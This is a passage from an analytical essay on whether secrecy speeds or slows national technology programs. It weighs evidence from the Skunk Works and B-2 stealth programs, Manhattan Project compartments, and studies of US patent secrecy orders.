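The Skunk Works flew its first stealth prototype, Have Blue, 20 months after signing the contract. The F-117 took 31 months. Westwick attributes some of this speed to secrecy, because fewer auditors and procurement officers were watching the engineers. Congress could not question the budget or call the managers to testify. Within each company, secrecy also protected the small stealth group from the larger bureaucracy.

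The leaders of the Manhattan Project had used secrecy in the same way to keep Congress and other agencies from interfering. Groves described the light supervision in interviews published by Manhattan Project Voices and the Nuclear Museum. As far as Groves knew, Harry Truman learned nothing about the project until he became president. Groves did not know whether Roosevelt had ever asked how it was going.

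If secrecy saves time in this way, the country's own slowdown (s) could be negative. Suppose outside auditors would have added four months to Have Blue's 20. Secrecy would then have made Lockheed a fifth faster, and the United States would have gained from it even if the Soviet Union had lost nothing.

Lockheed had several other advantages, though. It put its designers and production staff in the same building, so a machinist could tell a designer that a part was impossible to make. The government's program managers were technically trained and settled many things in conversation instead of by memo. The Pentagon had also paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s, and much of the science behind stealth was unclassified until the mid-1970s. The 20 months do not include that earlier work.

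An open project could have all these advantages. Light paperwork is the advantage most closely connected with secrecy. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6*, Groves explained that he avoided putting things in writing because anything on paper was a security hazard. But a government could also excuse a small open project from writing most of its reports.

General Dynamics received the contract for the F-16 fighter prototype in April 1972, under a program that the Air Force ran publicly, and the aircraft made its official first flight in February 1974, about 22 months later. Lockheed's task was arguably harder because its aircraft had to be nearly invisible to radar, but General Dynamics built a novel military aircraft almost as fast without hiding the program.

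The B-2 is an even better test because it was a stealth aircraft kept under stricter secrecy than the F-117. Northrop won the contract in 1981 and did not show the finished bomber until November 1988. Government auditors still scrutinized the program constantly despite the secrecy, and Northrop's engineers complained that this distracted them from hard technical problems. Secrecy also added paperwork. The company needed thousands of new workers, and a high-level clearance could take weeks or months, during which the company paid people who could not yet work on the aircraft.

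The B-2 was much larger and more complicated than the F-117, and Northrop had to redesign it in 1981 so that it could fly low as well as high. These differences probably account for most of the extra years. But they also suggest that the Skunk Works was fast mainly because its projects were small and its people were good. Secrecy may have saved the Skunk Works some months, but neither Westwick nor anyone else has shown how many.

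### Whether Congress can oversee a secret program

Secrecy that frees a good project from outside oversight can also protect a bad one. Audits can waste a competent engineer's time, but they may reveal a failure that a company has hidden for two years. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works after Johnson, wrote in his memoirs that the country needed to protect its technology but did not need secrecy "to cover up mistakes or to block oversight by outside agencies." He had gained as much as anyone from the freedom secrecy gave, so his warning deserves some weight.

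Collier writes that for years only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programs. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to keep even the cost of the B-2 secret, and Senator John Glenn warned him that this was eroding support for the bomber. In 1986 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, Les Aspin and Bill Dickinson, asked Weinberger for the program's most basic numbers. They accepted that some programs had to stay secret but wanted as much of the defense effort as possible to be open. Weinberger released some of the figures.

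Congress then went further in the defense authorization act for 1988 and 1989, which kept certain features of the B-2 classified but required the secretary of defense to disclose other information about the plane. The act also created reporting rules for special access programs in general, and those rules are still law. The Pentagon must give the defense committees a yearly report with a short description of each program, its milestones and its costs. It must also notify them 30 days before starting a new program. The secretary can withhold details from the full committees for security reasons, but must then give them to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

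The United States bought only 20 of the bombers at that stage, for $44.7 billion, or more than $2 billion each. The price per aircraft was high partly because development costs meant for a much larger fleet were spread over only 20. Earlier disclosure might have led Congress to cut the program sooner or Northrop to control its costs better, but Collier does not show that it would have done either.

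The B-2 case shows that legislators can learn what a secret weapon costs and when it is due while its design stays secret. Many of the B-2's innovations are still classified. Inman had argued in 1982 that congressional committees could challenge the government's claims in a secure setting. However, the rules do not give Congress independent experts, so a committee may see that a project is late but miss errors in its physics.

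Defending secrecy as a shield against interference raises a difficulty. If Congress oversees secret programs properly, they lose much of the freedom from interference that is supposed to make them faster. If Congress leaves them alone, the good projects may go faster, but the bad ones can last longer. A government could instead openly give small, capable teams fewer auditors, then let outside experts review the results.

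### What the defenders must show

Defenders who justify a secrecy rule by the lead it adds have to show that it slows rivals substantially. Carlucci and Inman showed that the Soviets collected a great deal, but not how much slower Soviet engineers would have been without that material. The delay must also last, which is probably more likely for manufacturing skills than for scientific ideas.

Finally, defenders of secrecy must show that it does little to slow the country that keeps the secrets, and they should count time saved by avoiding audits only if secrecy saved it. All of this evidence must concern the same secrecy rule. For example, the difficulty of copying a titanium aircraft is a good reason to guard Lockheed's welding methods, but it doesn't justify hiding a paper on radar scattering from American physicists.

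## Whether compartments slowed the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was very secret and very fast. Leslie Groves thought that dividing up its knowledge had helped. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who started the work, thought it had delayed the bomb by a year and a half. If Szilard was right, the project succeeded despite its compartments, so its speed is a poor argument for secrecy.

The scientists had two possible materials for a bomb. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and it is hard to separate because it behaves almost exactly like the rest. Plutonium forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. The Army pursued both, at sites spread across the country. Physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago designed the reactors, and the chemical company du Pont built the large ones at Hanford, in Washington State. Several companies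 ran plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, that enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235. The laboratory at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bomb.

### How the compartments worked

The Army forbade people to discuss anything beyond their own limited responsibilities, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Many workers did not know they were making a bomb, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts.

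The rule also divided senior scientists from each other. In February 1944 Szilard, who worked at Chicago, wrote *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, the government's head of wartime research. He complained that physicists in the rest of the project knew too little about one of the main enrichment methods to suggest improvements. Du Pont did send Chicago the blueprints of the Hanford reactors, but physicists there could not tell from blueprints alone whether the reactors would work.

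In what Szilard called the "question-answer" game, someone might ask the Chicago physicists how far apart two reactors should stand to be safe. If they were told nothing else, they would assume the worst about everything and answer ten miles. He thought they would have given a very different answer if they had seen the whole problem and could weigh safety against labor and time. The first three Hanford reactors stood ten miles apart, and the site needed 180 miles of roads and 160 miles of railroad. Szilard partly blamed the separation between the company and the laboratory, which would have existed without secrecy.

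Compartments were looser within Los Alamos. Oppenheimer, its director, held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about the laboratory's main problems, including those outside their own groups' work. Groves disliked the colloquium but let it continue. It gave any spy in the audience more to steal, and the Soviet Union did have spies at Los Alamos. But no one knew how to build a bomb, so they couldn't say in advance which scientist would need which fact. Because Los Alamos shared information this way, the project never tested strict compartments on the problem it understood least.

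### Condon's resignation

The looser rule did not cover contact with the other sites. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist, was one of only two administrative officers under Oppenheimer when the laboratory opened. He resigned on April 26, 1943. He believed the security arrangements would keep Los Alamos from working effectively with the parts of the project it depended on, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, an article on the laboratory's early days.

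Condon had been at Los Alamos less than six weeks when he resigned. A biographical article, *Edward Condon*, traces his quarrel with Groves to a discussion that Oppenheimer held in Chicago with Arthur Compton, the head of the Metallurgical Laboratory. Groves objected to the discussion, and Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up to Groves. In his resignation letter, Condon wrote that the security measures worried him so much that he would become depressed and ineffective, and that he would be more useful at Westinghouse.

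The letter is good evidence that Los Alamos lost an able administrator because of compartments. It is weak evidence that they delayed the bomb, because Condon left before the laboratory had much work to coordinate, so he was making a prediction. The project also did not lose him for long. By August 1943 he was leading the theoretical section of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in California, which developed the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium, according to AIP's *Edward Condon*, the summary of an interview he later gave to historians.

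### Szilard's eighteen months

On December 10, 1945, Szilard told a Senate committee that unnecessary military secrecy had delayed the bomb by at least eighteen months. A senator asked when the first bomb could have been ready, and the Associated Press reported his answer as "about the spring of 1944 according to my best guess." The first test took place in July 1945, about fifteen months later, so his two figures do not quite agree.

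Szilard said that compartments had kept American scientists from realizing that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. One group at Columbia University was measuring how uranium splits, and another, under the chemist Harold Urey, was working out how to separate its isotopes, the chemically identical forms that differ in weight. From the fall of 1940, the two groups could no longer talk freely. British physicists, who had no such restriction, combined the two lines of research and told the American government in the middle of 1941. Szilard said that if the Americans had realized this in the fall of 1940, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe.

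About nine months passed between the fall of 1940 and the middle of 1941, half of what he claimed. The Army did not take over the project until 1942, and Groves did not take charge until September of that year, so neither the Army nor his compartments could have caused this part of the delay, although the newspapers blamed the Army. His compartments may have caused other delays.

Even nine months may overstate the delay. In March 1940, several months before the American restriction began, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in Britain that a small bomb was possible. The Americans were already behind while they could still talk freely. Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist in the Columbia group, was mainly interested in making a reactor work. When the physicist Mark Oliphant visited him in 1941, he found that Fermi had no interest in bombs.

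Szilard also admitted in his 1944 notes that he had not written up measurements from 1939 that bore on the question, and said the restrictions had discouraged him. He thought he and Urey would have done the simple calculation if Urey had known the result and if they had expected proper support for separating isotopes. His account makes secrecy one of at least two causes, along with a lack of money.

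Several senators defended the Army by pointing out that the bomb had amazed the Germans in the summer of 1945. They were arguing that secrecy had kept knowledge from the enemy, which did not address Szilard's claim that it had also slowed the United States. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, arranged for Groves to receive the transcript in case he wanted to reply. Groves conceded to the Senate in 1946 that compartments had perhaps hindered some scientists, but he did not quantify the effect.

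Both men had reason to be biased, Szilard because of how Groves had treated him and Groves because he had his own record to defend. Groves took an instant dislike to Szilard and in October 1942 drafted a letter proposing to intern him for the rest of the war. According to the Department of Energy, Groves later kept investigators on Szilard despite what Groves himself called "the barrenness of the results".

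Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany while letting the people on the project talk to each other. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of nuclear secrecy in the United States, traces the wartime system back to the self-censorship that physicists began before the Army was involved. Szilard had been one of the first to press for that self-censorship. His complaint was about compartments in particular, which makes it more useful here than a general dislike of military rules would be.

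### The losses he listed in 1944

Szilard's notes for Bush are better evidence than the Senate testimony. He wrote them seventeen months before the first test, when he could not know how the project would turn out, and he listed cases he said he knew firsthand.

| What compartments delayed | Who did not know what | Time lost, by Szilard's account |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that a small uranium-235 bomb was possible | The fission and separation groups could not compare results | Fall of 1940 to mid-1941 |
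| A better way of making uranium metal | Szilard did not know that Urey's project had the starting material | 1941 to mid-1942 |
| Learning how pure the plutonium had to be | Szilard and Edward Teller could not discuss it | Six months |
| Theory of how to set off a bomb | Teller, not yet cleared, lacked information | No figure |
| The centrifuge, a spinning machine for separating uranium | Westinghouse engineers could not explain its importance to colleagues whose help they needed | No figure |

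The total time lost is not simply the sum of these delays, because some of them overlap, and a delay in one part of a project matters only if another part was waiting for it.

The uranium metal is the most convincing case on the list because the project was waiting for it. In 1942 the Chicago laboratory badly needed pure metal, and attempts to make it in quantity with calcium had failed. Szilard persuaded the Brush Beryllium Company to try magnesium on uranium tetrafluoride, and the first few experiments worked. Frank Spedding, a college professor, turned the method into an industrial process and was soon making two tons of metal a day. The first reactor started on December 2, 1942, which Szilard said was within two days of the pure materials becoming available.

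An earlier start on magnesium might therefore have produced the first reactor sooner. But Szilard complained in the same notes that the scientists had too little money until December 1941 and could not get the industrial help they wanted. Even if he had known about the tetrafluoride in 1941, he might not have been able to do much with it. The project did lose time, but probably less than he suggested.

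The six months on plutonium purity may not have slowed the project in the end. Impurities can release stray neutrons that set off a bomb too early, so chemists planned to make the plutonium extremely pure. In 1944 Los Alamos found that plutonium from large reactors itself emits too many neutrons for the planned design, however pure it is. The laboratory switched to a design that could tolerate these neutrons and no longer needed such pure plutonium.

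Historians disagree about how promising the centrifuge was. According to the Nuclear Museum, the machine used a lot of energy and broke down after running only briefly, and the Army dropped it in January 1944. Reed used Army documents in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* to show that engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed and had reached nearly the enrichment that theory predicted. His findings make the Army's decision look more questionable, but they do not show that freer talk at Westinghouse would have saved the centrifuge. Szilard himself thought the scientists knew too little about what had happened to be sure.

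Some of the longest delays in his notes had little to do with compartments. He thought the project lost four months because the Army chose an engineering firm that could not do the job, a mistake open projects also make, and another five because officials moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. He blamed both delays on officials who did not listen to scientists, but he thought compartments made this worse because scientists from different sites could not meet and put a common opinion on record.

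His engineering judgment was fallible too. He gave the Hanford reactors little better than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, and he doubted that the big gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge had better odds. Both worked. He was brilliant and often right about what the project had overlooked, but since he misjudged the plants in 1944, he could also have misjudged how much earlier they might have been finished.

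Szilard thought compartments had also ruined morale. He wrote that morale at Chicago could be tracked by counting the lights on in the physicists' offices after dinner, and that by February 1944 the lights were out. But by then du Pont had taken over the design of the reactors and turned down several offers of help, so the physicists had less reason to work late.

### The Navy's method of enriching uranium

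Historians know much more about how the Army was late to adopt thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium that the physicist Philip Abelson developed for the Navy. The apparatus was a tall column of nested pipes. Steam heated the inner pipe to about 280°C, water kept the next one at about 70°C, and a very thin layer of liquid uranium hexafluoride filled the gap between them. The lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, tended to gather near the hot wall and rise. After a few days, an operator could draw slightly enriched uranium from the top.

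The federal committee on uranium considered the method in 1940 and decided it was not worth pursuing, according to Atomic Archive. Abelson moved to the Naval Research Laboratory in June 1941. The Navy wanted reactors for submarines, and slightly enriching the uranium would make a reactor far smaller. In *Philip Abelson's Interview (1966)*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said enrichment could shrink a reactor from the size of a house to the size of a room.

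President Roosevelt wanted the bomb to be an Army program and had the Navy excluded from the deliberations, according to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*. But the people running the bomb program knew about Abelson's work. Bush and his deputy, James Conant, received reports on it in the summer of 1942 and decided it would take too long. Groves looked into the method soon after he took over. He concluded that it needed an impossible amount of steam and would cost, at a rough estimate, at least two billion dollars, according to an extract from his memoir in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025).

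Bush visited Abelson in January 1943 and encouraged the Navy to give him more support. A thorough review soon afterwards recommended expanding the work but not using it in place of gaseous diffusion, which scientists understood better. According to The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2*, a plant was estimated to take 18 months to build and then about 600 days to reach steady production, so one begun in early 1943 would not have reached that point until 1946.

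All these judgments concerned thermal diffusion as a way to enrich uranium from start to finish, and Abelson agreed that it was too slow for that. Everyone missed that it could do the first small step cheaply and quickly, and that another plant could use its product. Abelson could raise the uranium-235 content from 0.7 to 0.84 percent without much trouble. A plant that starts with material a fifth richer can produce roughly a fifth more of the final product with the same machines.

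Abelson continued his work, and in early 1943 he sent twenty or thirty pounds of his enriched material to Chicago. In January 1944 the Navy began building him a plant of 100 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. The yard put damaged submarines first and gave his project the lowest of 23 priorities. Secrecy limited his contact with the enrichment group at Columbia, but through what he called "a fairly good intelligence system of my own" he learned in general terms which of the Army's methods were in trouble.

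Abelson then made sure that a report of his results reached Los Alamos. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, he says he was told to bring a summary of his work to the balcony of the Warner Theatre one evening, where a man would approach him. The man was William Parsons, a naval officer at Los Alamos. Teller read Abelson's report at Los Alamos and told Oppenheimer. In late April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves, suggesting that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could feed the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, which was having serious problems.

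Groves immediately understood the point and sent a group to Philadelphia. He then gave a construction company 90 days to build S-50, a plant of 2,142 columns at Oak Ridge. The company finished in 69 days, according to the Nuclear Museum. Abelson recalled that the plant had the usual faults of anything built so quickly, and that the company, though it knew how to build a plant, didn't know how to run one. The plant therefore reached useful production later than the 69-day construction time suggests.

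### How much of that delay was secrecy

The Army could have seen that thermal diffusion was useful during the early 1943 review, but it did not act until a little over a year later. Groves told the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that he greatly regretted the failure to consider the method as one step in a longer process.

Rivalry between the Army and the Navy was certainly involved, and Abelson said it had been intense before the war. His superior, Ross Gunn, had sat on the original uranium committee, but a series of reorganizations had pushed him out by the time Groves first visited. After that visit the Army tried to stop the Navy's work.

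Compartments kept Abelson's method from most of the people who might have seen a use for it. Physicists on the Army's side knew that their plants needed help, and his method could help them, but they and Abelson had few legitimate ways to learn about each other. Once his report reached scientists who could discuss the whole problem, the idea went up to Groves quickly. In an open project, someone might well have made the connection in 1943.

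But the officials who rejected thermal diffusion had the relevant reports. Bush, Conant and Groves all knew that it produced slightly enriched uranium, and none of them thought of using it as a first step. Their mistake was probably the main cause of the delay, and compartments made it less likely that anyone would correct it. Nobody can say how much of the delay, about fifteen months, was due to misjudgment, how much to rivalry and how much to secrecy.

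The delay to the bomb itself was much shorter than that. S-50 drew its steam from the gaseous diffusion project's power plant, which was almost complete in 1944 but did not exist in early 1943. The electromagnetic plant, which was to use S-50's enriched uranium, was only reaching large-scale operation in 1944. An S-50 built a year earlier would have needed its own boilers, and for much of that year the electromagnetic plant would not have been ready to use its uranium.

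An invented example shows how a delay in S-50 becomes a shorter delay in the bomb. Suppose the electromagnetic plant needs ten months to make the uranium for one bomb from ordinary material, and richer material from S-50 raises its output by a fifth. The plant finishes in about 9.3 months if the richer material arrives after six months, and in about 8.3 months if it is there from the start. In this example, having S-50 six months earlier brings the bomb forward by one month.

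The episode also shows that compartments were looser in practice than the rules required. Abelson's informal contacts gave the project an idea that had not come through official channels. Because people got around the rules in this way, the project's record probably understates how much strict compartments would slow research.

### Feynman's two stories

Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, described two occasions when people worked badly because nobody had told them what they were doing. He told both stories about thirty years later, in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*.

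In the first, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found workers handling uranium in a way that would become dangerous as it became richer in uranium-235. The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and thought any smaller amount was safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in it. Such a reaction could have killed workers with radiation and closed part of the plant.

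Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger to the plant's staff, but the Army was reluctant to tell them so much. Oppenheimer had told Feynman to say, if he met resistance, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how the danger arose. The Army gave way, and the engineers changed their plans.

No accident happened, so the only documented delay is the time spent on the changes. But ignorance at Oak Ridge had also created a risk of further delay. If there had been a one-in-ten chance of an accident that stopped production for six months, the expected delay would have been about 18 days. This kind of risk is easy to overlook when a project ends well. It was also hard to prevent, because nobody at Oak Ridge knew enough to ask the right question.

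In the second, more famous story, the Army sent young soldiers with technical ability to Los Alamos to run punched-card calculating machines. They did long calculations for the bomb without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them what the work was for. They became excited, started working at night, thought of better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

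The group's pace rose ninefold, from one problem every three months to three every month. If ignorance of the work's purpose explained the whole difference, secrecy had slowed the group by about 89 percent.

Learning what the work was for almost certainly did not explain all of the group's speedup. Feynman had recently taken over the group, and he thought his predecessor had become too fascinated by the machines to supervise the work properly. The group also learned to run several problems through the machines at once, using cards of different colors, and nine months of practice must have helped. The problems may also have differed in length. No second group got the new manager and methods without being told the purpose of its work, so the story is not a controlled comparison. It also relies on the memory of Feynman, who loved telling anecdotes.

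Telling the soldiers what their work was for may have led to some of the better methods. People who understand a calculation can see which steps they can combine or run in parallel, and people who care about the result have a reason to look. It would therefore be wrong to subtract the whole effect of the new methods and attribute only the remaining speedup to lifting secrecy. Ignorance probably slowed this group noticeably, but Feynman's numbers are not enough to determine by how much.

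Telling the soldiers the purpose of their work was also a remedy that posed little risk to secrecy. They already lived behind the fence at Los Alamos and handled the numbers every day. A spy among them would have learned something important from being told the purpose, but the Army did not have to show them the rest of the project.

### Whether anyone can estimate the total

Szilard's figure of eighteen months is hard to believe as an estimate of how much the Army's compartments delayed the bomb. Groves took charge in September 1942, and the first test came 34 months later. If his compartments alone had added eighteen of those months, an open project would have gone from his appointment to a bomb in sixteen months. Du Pont's schedule for the Hanford reactors allowed that long for construction alone, from the choice of design in February 1943 to the planned start in June 1944, before the reactors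 had made any plutonium.

It is less absurd if we count from the fall of 1940, when the first restrictions began, about 57 months before the test. The table shows, for three possible delays, how much secrecy would have slowed the leader and how much it would have to slow a follower to make up for that, if the follower moved at 0.9 of the leader's pace.

| Delay to the bomb | Own slowdown | Denial needed to break even |
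|---|---|---|
| 18 months (Szilard's claim) | 32% | 35% |
| 9 months (fall of 1940 to mid-1941) | 16% | 18% |
| 3 months (illustrative) | 5% | 6% |

The evidence is not enough to choose between the last two rows, or to rule out an even smaller loss. Records and firsthand accounts show that compartments kept Szilard from the material he needed for making uranium metal, helped keep Abelson's method from people who could have used it, and left workers at Oak Ridge ignorant of a serious danger, but not how much earlier the bomb would have been ready if everyone had known. The eighteen-month figure is only Szilard's assertion, and the mechanism he offered would explain at most half of it.

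The Army also had enough money to pay for its mistakes. It built plants for electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and thermal diffusion, and it also made plutonium. When one method fell behind, another could help it or take its place, so ignorance in one compartment seldom stopped the whole project. The same compartments could have caused much longer delays in a project with a single method and an ordinary budget.

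## Whether secrecy slows a country's own inventors

We can't measure how compartmentalization affected the Manhattan Project's speed, because nobody can rerun the project without it. But during the same war, the US government ordered thousands of other inventors to keep their work secret, and it later lifted most of the remaining orders on a single day. The patents that followed provide the best available data on how much secrecy hinders a country's own inventors.

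In July 1940, Congress gave the patent office the power to order that inventions be kept secret. Examiners sent applications that seemed to concern national defense to staff from four government agencies for review. If any agency wanted secrecy, the office issued an order. The inventor got a form letter, could not appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for disclosing the invention. By the summer of 1945 the office had issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. At their highest annual rates, orders covered 61 percent of radar patents and 71 percent of cryptography patents.

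Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, traced what happened to these inventions in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (*Management Science*, 2023). He found 8,475 of the secret applications in the archives of wartime agencies, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept those secret after the war. The effect sizes given here come from the article's manuscript, Gross (2022).

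### Comparing long secrecy with short secrecy

Gross mainly measured follow-on invention (new work that builds on an earlier invention) by counting citations in later patents. Examiners look up similar earlier patents when deciding whether an invention is new, and since February 1947 the patent office has printed those references on the new patent. An invention that many later patents cite has probably led to a lot of follow-on work.

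Secret patents collected more than one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent of the same technical class and year. This doesn't show that secrecy encouraged follow-on work, because officials had picked these patents for their importance, and important inventions attract follow-on work anyway.

Gross got around this by using how the program ended. The patent office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on November 30, 1945, so an inventor who filed in 1940 might have kept silent for five years, and one who filed in the spring of 1945 for only a few months. An order delayed a 1940 application by about two and a half years and a 1945 application by almost nothing. For each year, Gross measured the gap in citations between secret patents and others in the same class, then checked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

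This comparison is valid if officials chose equally important inventions early and late in the war. Nothing in their surviving memos suggests that the standard changed, and the features of patents that usually predict citations, such as length, stayed stable. Gross also examined 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. The pattern should have appeared in these patents too if something else about the war years had caused it, but it did not.

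By design, the study compares long secrecy with short secrecy, never with openness, so it misses any damage that even a few months of secrecy might do.

### What happened to follow-on inventions

Across all the patents, longer secrecy made no detectable difference to whether an invention was cited. A difference appears only among inventors who did not work for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that contracted out most wartime research. Their secret inventions filed in 1945, which stayed secret for less time, were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, relative to similar patents. Since 86 percent of the patents in this group got at least one citation, that is a difference of about 15 percent. The range of uncertainty is wide, from roughly 4 to 21 percentage points.

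An effect found in one group but not in the whole sample deserves some suspicion, but the difference between contractors and everyone else was itself statistically significant. It also has a plausible explanation. Contractors could ask permission to disclose a secret invention to others in the war effort, particularly military suppliers. Secrecy may have done them little harm because the people most likely to use their work could still learn of it. Contractors were also bigger on average and had the government as a customer, so sharing may not be the whole explanation.

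*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross 2019), an earlier draft, has some evidence on sharing that the later version leaves out of its main results. In December 1941, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four big American rubber companies agreed to exchange patents and technical information on synthetic rubber. Gross compared the text of later rubber patents with the members' earlier ones and found that later patents generally resembled the secret ones less than the open ones. But later in the war, the members' own new patents became more similar to the secret patents in the pool. This is consistent with the pool undoing part of the harm from secrecy for its members but not for outsiders.

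The follow-on work lost to secrecy seems to have been modest. Longer secrecy reduced the chance that an invention got one or two citations but had no detectable effect on whether it got many, presumably because inventors found the most fertile ideas anyway. The gap in citations was also concentrated in patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and it faded later. So secrecy mostly delayed lines of work rather than ending them, but a delay of a few years matters in an arms race.

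### What happened to the inventors and their products

Gross also followed the patent holders, most of them companies, to see whether they returned to the fields where they had received secrecy orders. The table compares a holder whose wartime applications in a field all became secret with one that had almost none made secret. It shows how the chance of filing any patent in that field changed, in percentage points, relative to the early 1930s.

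| Period | All holders | Outside OSRD | Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1950 | −27 | −40 | −67 |
| 1951–1955 | −30 | −38 | −65 |
| 1956–1960 | −25 | −26 | −40 |

Most firms were far from the extreme. For a firm with a tenth of its applications secret, the same estimates imply a drop of about 3 points. OSRD contractors and large firms showed no clear effect.

It is odd that an order that ended in 1945 still mattered in 1960. Gross suggests that firms had moved their research elsewhere and found it costly to go back, or that they feared new orders once Congress made the system permanent in 1951. Some may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. He doubts that this explains most of the decline, because large firms are usually better at relying on trade secrets, yet they changed their behavior least. Another possibility is that the military stopped buying.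 The most heavily restricted patent classes kept growing after the war, which counts against that explanation, but the growth could have come from other firms.

The evidence on commercialization comes from Du Pont, the country's largest chemical company. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in the company's product catalogs. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. The evidence covers only one company, and a rival product could have served the same customers, but it shows that secrecy orders kept goods off the market for a few years.

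Gross ran two more tests using technical vocabulary. Outside the OSRD contractors, a new term from a secret 1940 patent was 67 percentage points less likely to reach ten later patent titles than a term from a patent that officials had reviewed and left open. For terms from 1944, the gap was reversed. Fewer than a hundred terms in the study came from secret patents, so the direction of these results is more believable than their size. The second test covered the full text of patents and a large collection of scanned books. Words from secret patents (Gross's summary for the economics site VoxEU gives "radar" and "penicillin" as examples) were no more common than other new words until 1945, and then their use jumped and stayed high. Gross concludes that the secrecy orders kept the technology out of public view. His data cannot show whether Germany or Japan would have made use of it.

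The 2019 draft emphasized two other results. A secret patent from 1945 reached half of its eventual citations nearly two years sooner than one from 1940. In the patent classes with the most orders, the share of patents going to newcomers fell by nearly 10 percent after the war and took until the mid-1950s to recover. The later version replaces both in its main results with the analysis of individual firms. The finding about newcomers fits Kantrowitz's worry about unknown outsiders, but it now carries less weight.

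### Secrecy orders since 1951

A second study, *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), covers a more ordinary period than the war. It began with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had kept secret under orders it later lifted. These orders lasted 4.1 years on average.

Nobody can cite a secret patent, so the researchers counted citations to the older, public patents that secret inventions built on. Suppose a secret application for a night-vision lens builds on a public patent for a glass coating. The researchers would count the new patents that cited the coating patent while the lens was secret, then compare that number with the count for a second coating patent of the same class and year whose own successor had stayed open. The two older patents also had to have equal numbers of citations up to the date of the secrecy order,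 so that they looked equally promising. This left 1,313 older patents that led to secret inventions and 3,176 that led to open ones.

While an order was in force, follow-on inventions arrived 40 percent more slowly. The shortfall continued after the order ended and was about as large among firms outside the defense industry. The effect is much larger than the one in Gross, perhaps because this study compares secrecy with openness. The matching cannot rule out that officials tend to hide inventions in areas where other people's work is also about to move into classified programs, in which case some of the missing patents exist but are secret too.

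These orders are rare today. Between 2005 and 2015, the patent office issued one for about every 5,000 applications. The latest official total is 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Unofficial pages such as *Your patent sucks*, a transcript of a video about secrecy orders, put the 2025 figure at 6,543. The total keeps rising because the government seldom lifts an order. It issued 674 in the five years to 2024 and lifted 81, according to the Federation of American Scientists. When the Federation asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received a patent, the patent office had no record of one.

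Nestor (2026) calculated in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that private inventors received an average of only 15 new secrecy orders a year between 2020 and 2024. Inventors can hardly predict an order, because the list of topics that trigger a review is classified. The latest public version, from 1971, included solar cells and inflatable boats. Fifteen orders a year will not slow American technology much, but they may be ruinous for the inventors who receive them.

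Putting the 40 percent into the earlier accounting gives a rough idea of scale. If secrecy covers one invention in 25, as in the war, and each secret invention loses 40 percent of its follow-on work, the country loses 1.6 percent of follow-on invention overall. In radar at its wartime peak, with 61 percent of inventions secret, the loss is 24 percent. If the country's own progress slows by those same percentages and a follower moves at 0.9 of the leader's pace, secrecy benefits the leader on balance only if it slows the follower by about 2 percent across all technology, or by 27 percent in radar. The calculation applies a peacetime estimate to wartime and assumes that progress falls in proportion to follow-on inventions, so it is useful only for showing that secrecy slows a country much more when it covers most of a field than when it covers little of it.

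### What patent citations cannot show

Some of the missing follow-on work may have happened in secret. Wartime inventors could offer their secret inventions to the government, and many did. A navy laboratory that learned of a secret sonar invention could improve it for years without filing a patent, or file one that was also kept secret. Both studies would count those improvements as lost, although the country had them and they might be the follow-on work that mattered most in a military rivalry.

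Citation counts also don't measure military usefulness. A patent that builds on a radar invention may describe a better antenna for a bomber or a better way to thaw frozen fish. If secrecy prevented the second, consumers lost something but the armed forces lost very little. Secrecy could also do military harm that barely shows up in the counts, for example if a few skilled radar firms moved into household appliances and patented just as much there.

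No patent citations survive from before 1947, so the main results miss whatever people invented and patented during the war. Examiners added most of the citations in that period, so a citation shows that two inventions are closely related but not that the second inventor had read about the first. Engineers who did not build on a secret invention may also have worked on something else instead, so Gross could not tell whether the country as a whole invented less.

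I think the two studies together are fairly good evidence that secrecy slows domestic invention in the fields it covers, but weak evidence about the size of the military loss.
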